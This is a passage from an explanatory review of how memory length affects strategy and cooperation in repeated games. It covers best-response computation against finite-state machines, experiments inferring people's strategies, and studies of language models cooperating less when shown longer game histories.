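*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues on when Q-learners move from mutual defection to cooperation. That work assumes that the two players' estimates are linked. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) notes that symmetric learning equilibria also exist with two rounds of memory. But it adds that memory may not be enough when players keep meeting anonymous strangers, because they would need to know what a new partner did before.

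In competitive games, memory can make learning less stable. Fujimoto and colleagues show that in games such as matching pennies, one round of memory adds no new equilibrium, and both players should still choose at random after every outcome. Learners without memory circle this equilibrium, but learners with memory move away from it and spend longer and longer near extreme strategies. Small initial differences can lead to very different paths. The result does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where memory creates new cooperative equilibria.

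### Computing a best response

If the player knows the opponent's machine, no trial and error is necessary. The player only has to find the cycle of states with the highest average payoff. Against the three-state machine for Tit for Two Tats, there are four cycles to compare:

| States the opponent repeats | The player's moves | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 |
| 1, 2 | D, C | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | D, D, C | 3.33 |
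| 3 | D | 1 |

The best response is to alternate. Larger machines have too many cycles to list, but a standard algorithm finds the best cycle in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. A machine with 16 states and two possible moves has 32 transitions, so the product is 16 × 32 = 512.

Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. This means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the machines' size. If the number of players can grow, the problem becomes hard. One opponent with ten states can put the player in ten situations, but nine such opponents can put the player in up to a billion, one for each combination of states.

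Uncertainty about a single opponent causes a similar explosion. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games with mixed strategies*, considers an opponent who draws a machine at random from a known list. The player has to track which machines are still possible and what state each would be in. If each machine has 16 states, it is either ruled out or in one of those 16, so three machines give at most 17³, or 4,913, combinations, and 20 machines give up to about 4 × 10²⁴. Ben-Porath proved that finding a best response is hard in general, and so is checking whether a given machine is one. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of possible machines is fixed in advance.

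Limiting a player's own memory can make its best response harder to compute. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn your opponent's strategy (in polynomial time)!*, attribute this result to Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*. A player with as many states as the opponent can give each of the opponent's states its own response. A player with fewer has to decide which situations to treat alike, and the best choice for one may depend on all the others. With only eight states there are 2⁵⁶ Moore machines, too many to try one by one. Designing a strategy with a small memory may therefore take a lot of computation, even if running it takes little.

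Finding a best response can also require more storage than using it. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame point out that every finite-state machine has a best response that is also a finite-state machine. But there may be no single finite-state machine that can find a best response to every such opponent. A Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited storage, can always find one.

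### Learning an opponent's machine

A player who doesn't know the opponent's machine may have to learn it by watching its moves. Mor and colleagues show that the number of rounds this takes can grow exponentially with the machine's size. In their example, half of the machine's states follow a cycle that gives both players reasonable payoffs. If the player departs from the cycle, the machine switches to the other half and defects until the player plays a secret sequence of C and D.

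With 20 states, the secret sequence has ten moves and 1,024 possibilities. With 40 states, there are about a million possibilities. The machine defects throughout, so the player can't tell whether a wrong guess was nearly right. Avoiding the punishment is also hard, because a player who doesn't know the cycle has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing its ten moves the first time.

Two machines with the same number of states can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. A machine that requires ten cooperative moves in a row before it forgives is as large as one that requires a random sequence of ten moves, but it is much easier to understand. Mor and colleagues define a class of simple machines in which states with the same outcome are next to each other, as in five rounds of CC followed by three of DD. There are fewer than 24Q³ such machines with Q states. For Q = 20, that is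 fewer than 192,000, compared with about 10⁵⁸ Moore machines of that size. Mor and colleagues prove that a player can learn a machine from this class in polynomial time, provided the player knows in advance that the opponent belongs to the class and the opponent is not learning too.

For competitive games, Mor and colleagues cite a more encouraging result. Fortnow and Whang proved that a player can find the best strategy against an unknown machine in polynomial time, even though a guesser in matching pennies may need exponentially many states to win. The first result measures time, while the second counts states. A learner can write down 1,000 moves in 1,000 bits, but a finite-state machine needs a separate state for every possible record of those moves.

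In principle, a huge machine could avoid learning by storing the right response to every possible opponent in advance. Mor and colleagues object that such a machine would take far too long to build. It would also replace learning with a table of everything the player could learn.

### Running the finished strategy

After training, a longer memory adds little to the time needed for each move. A player with a lookup table reads one entry per round, whether the table has four rows or a million. A finite-state machine also reads one cell per round, and the library's network with five hidden nodes does 90 multiplications per round. As memory grows, training becomes a problem long before storage does. At one bit per row, a table for ten rounds takes 131 kilobytes and a table for 20 rounds takes 137 gigabytes.

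Transformers, by contrast, can need more memory and computation per move as the game goes on. The full-history transformer in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* has three layers, each 256 numbers wide, and keeps two sets of numbers per layer for every earlier round. It therefore stores 1,536 numbers per round, or about 307,000 after 200 rounds, and uses all of them before each move. The recurrent network with the same width and depth carries forward only 768 numbers, however long the game lasts.

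## How much of the past do people and language models use?

The code of a tournament program shows exactly what it remembers, but we have to infer what people remember from their moves, which usually fit several strategies. Tit for Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Tit for Two Tats all cooperate until someone defects, so if two people cooperate in all 20 rounds of a game, each could be following any of these strategies, or could be cooperating without remembering anything.

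### Inferring strategies from moves

Researchers usually start with a list of candidate strategies and estimate how common each one is. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, describe a widely used method from the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. It assumes that each person follows one strategy on the list and makes the move it prescribes with probability β. If m of a person's moves match a strategy and e do not, then

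likelihood of the moves under that strategy = βᵐ × (1 − β)ᵉ

The researcher then looks for the value of β and the share of each strategy that make everyone's moves, taken together, most likely.

Suppose two Tit for Tat players meet for 20 rounds, and one of them defects on purpose in round 10 to see what happens. They then take turns defecting until the end. Nineteen of the first defector's moves match Tit for Tat, and 15 match Grim. With β at 0.95, Tit for Tat is 19⁴ (about 130,000) times as likely as Grim. The method therefore classifies this player as Tit for Tat and treats the deliberate defection as one mistake, although it reduced the pair's cooperative moves from 40 to 29.

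Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed five studies with 17 experimental conditions. Romero and Rosokha report that five strategies accounted for most behaviour in 16 of those conditions: Tit for Tat, Grim, Always Defect, Always Cooperate, and a version of Tit for Tat that opens with defection. None of these strategies uses information from before the last round.

This is good evidence that short strategies describe most choices, but it doesn't show that people remember only one round. The method can find only strategies on the list, and ordinary play rarely produces the histories needed to tell strategies apart. When Romero and Rosokha paired eight common strategies in all 64 possible ways, the pairings produced only eight different sequences of moves. For example, a researcher needs an opponent who defects three times and then cooperates to distinguish a player who retaliates after three defections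 in a row from one who defects forever after them.

### Letting people write their own rules

Romero and Rosokha avoided some of this guesswork by having people write down their strategies. They recruited 116 students, most of whom played 60 repeated games, with a 95% chance of another round after each round. The payoffs were 32 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, 50 for a lone defector and 12 for a lone cooperator. The analysis covers the 82 students who correctly answered at least 18 of 20 questions about the task.

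Each rule gave a sequence of recent rounds and the move to play after it. If several rules fitted the history, the one with the longest sequence determined the move. Everyone also had a rule for the first round and a default for when no other rule fitted. Tit for Tat takes four rules: cooperate in the first round, cooperate by default, defect after CD and defect after DD.

The students first chose their moves directly. They then played ten games while writing rules, which they could overrule at any time but did in only 4% of rounds. After that, their rules played 30 games without them. Writing rules didn't noticeably change how much people cooperated.

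Seventy-four of the 82 students had a rule covering three or more rounds at some point, and 65 used one at least once. About a quarter of all moves came from rules longer than one round. These figures don't directly measure memory depth. A long rule may prescribe the same move as the default and so add nothing, but a Tit for Tat player who cooperates by default still has to check that the opponent did not defect in the last round.

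Forty of the students had a long rule that made them defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation, and 33 of them used it. Romero and Rosokha suggest that such a rule tests whether the opponent can be exploited. Against Tit for Tat, a player who defects once and then accepts the retaliation loses only 2 points, earning 50 + 12 = 62 over two rounds compared with 64 for cooperating. Against Grim, the player loses 7 points in every round after the defection.

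These tests help explain why cooperation declined within games. In one group, it fell from 65% in the first four rounds to 51% in the last four, averaged over 20 of the games that the rules played alone. Romero and Rosokha then simulated games between all the students' strategies, with and without the rules longer than one round. Cooperation was 69% in the first four rounds either way, but in the last four it was 54% with the longer rules and 66% without them.

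About 60% of the students' strategies didn't exactly match any of 20 standard ones. But when Romero and Rosokha grouped them by their moves against random opponents, about three-quarters fell into groups centred on Tit for Tat, Grim, Always Defect or a version of Tit for Tat that opens with defection. Most students had a simple strategy with a few additions that were rarely used.

To find out whether the usual method would detect such additions, the researchers simulated 82 players with known strategies and a 5% error rate. They gave some of the players an extra rule, which was to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation:

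| Players with the extra rule | Cooperation | Estimated share of Tit for Tat | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 30% | 0.95 |
| Half | 42% | 30% | 0.92 |
| All | 35% | 30% | 0.91 |

The estimated share of Tit for Tat didn't change, even when every player used three rounds of memory. The method treated the extra rule as a higher rate of mistakes. So a finding that most people play memory-one strategies with a few errors doesn't rule out longer memory that has a large effect on cooperation.

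The way researchers ask people for their strategies also affects the results. Dal Bó and Fréchette had people design strategies for a game with the same payoffs and chance of another round as Romero and Rosokha's, but allowed only one round of memory. Of these strategies, 25% were Tit for Tat, 22% Always Defect and 6% Grim. The corresponding groups in Romero and Rosokha's experiment made up 30%, 12% and 21%.

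### Patience in noisy games

People have more reason to look beyond the last round when moves can go wrong, because a single defection may be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) found that when conditions in such games favoured cooperation, successful players tended not to retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. A player who waits for a second defection before retaliating has to remember the first.

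Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui later let people choose from a list of 20 strategies for a noisy game with an 87.5% chance of another round. Romero and Rosokha report that the most common choices were Always Defect, Tit for Two Tats, and a lenient version of Grim that waits for two defections. The last two need more than one round of memory. The list may have influenced the result, since some people might not have thought of these strategies on their own.

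### Making it harder to remember

Another approach is to interfere with memory and see whether play changes. In *Working Memory Constrains Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998), Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had students play either without interruption or with a turn of the card-matching game Memory after each round. Most uninterrupted students' play resembled Win-Stay Lose-Shift, while most interrupted students played more like Generous Tit for Tat. Unlike Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Generous Tit for Tat doesn't require players to remember their own last move.

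Updating a memory of past rounds may be harder than retaining it. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports three experiments in which people played while doing another memory task. Their use of strategies suffered when the other task made them keep updating what they remembered, but not when they only had to retain it. A player who tracks the last few rounds has to update that memory after every round.

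Distraction does not always affect cooperation. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, found no effect in a game where players moved one after the other and met partners whose faces looked trustworthy or untrustworthy. The same researchers did find an effect in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), where both players moved at once and could then punish each other. Participants who had to classify tones as they played cooperated and punished less. A distracting task can affect attention and self-control as well as memory, so these experiments can't establish how many past rounds people normally use.

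### Choosing how many rounds people can see

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, controlled how many past meetings players could see. They divided 368 students into groups of eight and rematched them at random in each of 150 rounds, so any two students met about 21 times. The students didn't know whom they were facing, so they couldn't keep track of individuals. The screen showed both players' moves from their last L meetings, where L was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the session. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

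Cooperation fell to about 10% when players saw no history, but ended above 50% when they could see one to four past meetings. Over the second half of the experiment, it was highest with two visible meetings, at about 60%. This was significantly higher than with none or four, but not with one or three. The experiment is strong evidence that some history helps, but much weaker evidence that two meetings are best.

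Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. People who saw only cooperation were less likely to defect if the record was longer. But a defection in the record had a strong negative effect, and a longer record left more room for one. In their model, a player who saw n cooperative moves by the partner in L meetings cooperates with probability

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σᴸ)

They set α to 0.0969 and σ to 0.3001 to fit the observed averages. With these values, the probability after a perfect record is 91% with two meetings and 99% with four. After a record that is half defection, it is 80% with two meetings and 76% with four. The model fits the averages well, but this is weak support for the explanation because two numbers were adjusted to match only four averages.

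### Giving language models a longer history

A person who plays 80 rounds will forget most of them. A large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, can receive all 80 as text before every move. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested whether this helps models cooperate. They used seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and had copies of the same model play each other in four games:

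- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation paid 200 and mutual defection 100, while a lone defector got 300.
- **Public goods game:** three players each kept a point or put it in a pool. The pool grew by half, and all three shared it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and if the claims differed, the lower claimant got a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
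- **Trust game:** mutual cooperation paid 10 each and mutual defection 4 each, but the two players had different payoffs when their moves differed.

The games lasted up to 500 rounds. Before each move, the model received the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues told the model that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the goal was to maximize total payoff over the long run. They ran each combination three times. They added no execution errors, but the models' answers contained some randomness.

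In the prisoner's dilemma, most models needed only one round of history to cooperate every time:

| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | The other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 81.7% | 3% to 54% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 93.6% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 94.3% | 100% |
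| 40 | 12.3% | 91.3% | 100% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 85.3% | 100% |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's decline came between three and five rounds, so it did not take a very long history to disrupt cooperation. Longer histories did more damage in the other games. The averages below cover all seven models:

| Game | Models classed as declining | Cooperation with 2 rounds | Cooperation with 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
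| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 7 | 98% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 5 of 7 | 78% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 of 7 | 74% | 39% |
| Trust game | 6 of 7 | 58% | 23% |

Liu and colleagues report a decline in cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but they set no minimum size for a decline. They say they count a combination as stable if cooperation stays at 95% or more at all history lengths, and as declining otherwise. Mistral-7B counts as declining in the trust game because its cooperation fell from 37.8% to 34.8%. They also applied the rule loosely, counting Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as stable in the trust game although its cooperation fell to 90.2% with ten visible rounds.

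The main finding holds without these cases. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three smaller declines were all for Mistral-7B. But some of the individual averages are unreliable because they come from three runs with very different results. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time with ten visible rounds but 34% with 40, where the standard deviation was 47 points.

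### Why more history reduced cooperation

A short window helps players forget mistakes. Suppose each of two players defects by chance in 1% of rounds. Two rounds of history contain no defection 96% of the time, but 80 rounds contain none only 20% of the time. A player who defects after seeing any defection in the window would therefore nearly always cooperate if it saw two rounds, but rarely if it saw 80. Models shown a long history could still ignore everything except the last round. Several kept cooperating even though their reasoning often mentioned past defections.

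Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem was the amount of text or what it contained. In the trust game, they always showed five of the models 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column shows cooperation when only the latest two rounds were real:

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
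| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

The length of the history can't explain these differences between the last two columns. But all five models cooperated more with the invented rounds than with just two real rounds, so the invented rounds did more than remove past defections from the history. A long record of cooperation increased cooperation, and a long record of defection reduced it. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative invented history but only 3.1% when the invented history also included defections.

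Another test gave players unequal histories. In the trust game, a copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B that was shown two rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time, while its partner, which was shown 80, cooperated 4.2% of the time. But Player 2 always had the longer history, and the two players have different roles in the trust game, which could account for part of the gap. The public goods game is a fairer test because all players have the same payoffs. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B was shown two rounds and the other two copies were shown 80, the first cooperated 37.7% of the time and the others 5.0%. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B and 5 for Gemma-3-12B, but close to zero for the two Llama models.

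Liu and colleagues also had the models answer without writing out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven, where it was already 100%. The largest change was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100%. But Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 53% to zero in the public goods game. Even without written reasoning, longer histories sometimes reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 96.8% with two visible rounds to 25.3% with 80.

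Some of the three-round runs meant to exclude written reasoning may have included it by mistake. Without written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in the public goods game 79% of the time when given three rounds of history, but never at any other history length. The 79% is close to its 71% with reasoning, and several other models show a similar jump at three rounds.

In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words about trust and cooperation with 80 rounds of history than with two, while its use of words about risk and betrayal fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models considered future benefits less, rather than becoming more suspicious. Word counts can't establish whether the change in wording or the defection came first, because a model already stuck in mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

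To test whether reasoning about long-term benefits causes cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game that emphasized those benefits. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation also rose in three games that the training did not include: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

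Liu and colleagues selected the training texts for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% of texts with this kind of reasoning ended in cooperation. The model may therefore simply have learned to cooperate whatever the other player does. Games between two copies of the trained model can't rule this out. A game against Always Defect would be a better test, because a model that had learned to respond to long-term incentives would stop cooperating.

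### Frontier models with short histories

The models in that experiment were smaller or older than the leading commercial ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with two weaker models, in the same four kinds of game. It paired each model with itself and with the others. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they played once and 0.59 when they played repeatedly and could see the last three rounds.

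Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of visible rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference to repeated play. They tried only two, three and four rounds, so their result is compatible with the decline that Liu and colleagues found. Five of Liu and colleagues' seven models cooperated in every round when they could see that many rounds or far more, and even GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell only from 92% to 85% between two and three visible rounds.

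The games in *CoopEval* were also short. With the standard 80% chance of another round, only 41% of games reach a fifth round, the first in which seeing four past rounds gives a player more information than seeing three. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models would respond to 80 rounds of history.

The number of visible rounds mattered more when partners changed after every round and each model saw its new partner's record with other players. The models cooperated less when these records were longer. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners with no record, so they were not simply rewarding good behaviour.

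### What better reasoning could achieve

A model that reasoned well about its opponent could use a long history to learn the opponent's strategy. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that do this in three steps:

1. Work out from the history how likely each possible strategy of the opponent is.
2. Draw one of these strategies at random, according to its probability.
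3. Play a best response to the strategy drawn.

For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its opponent plays Tit for Tat and a 10% chance that it always cooperates. Nine times in ten, the agent would draw Tit for Tat and cooperate. Otherwise it would draw "always cooperate" and defect, and it would learn from the opponent's next move which strategy the opponent was using.

Kang proves that the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents' strategies may have limited memory, but their initial beliefs must not rule out what their opponents do. The theorem also excludes some competitive games, such as rock-paper-scissors. An agent that predicts only the opponent's next move and responds to it has a weaker guarantee. Its play ends up near an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual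 defection.

Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, agreed with these predictions. But Kang got this behaviour by having the model follow the three steps as an explicit procedure, so the result doesn't show that models reason this way when they are only given a long history.

The theorem also does not guarantee cooperation, since constant mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A model that ends up in mutual defection after seeing 80 rounds may therefore have reached a stable outcome, but its payoff is much lower than when it cooperated after seeing only one or two.
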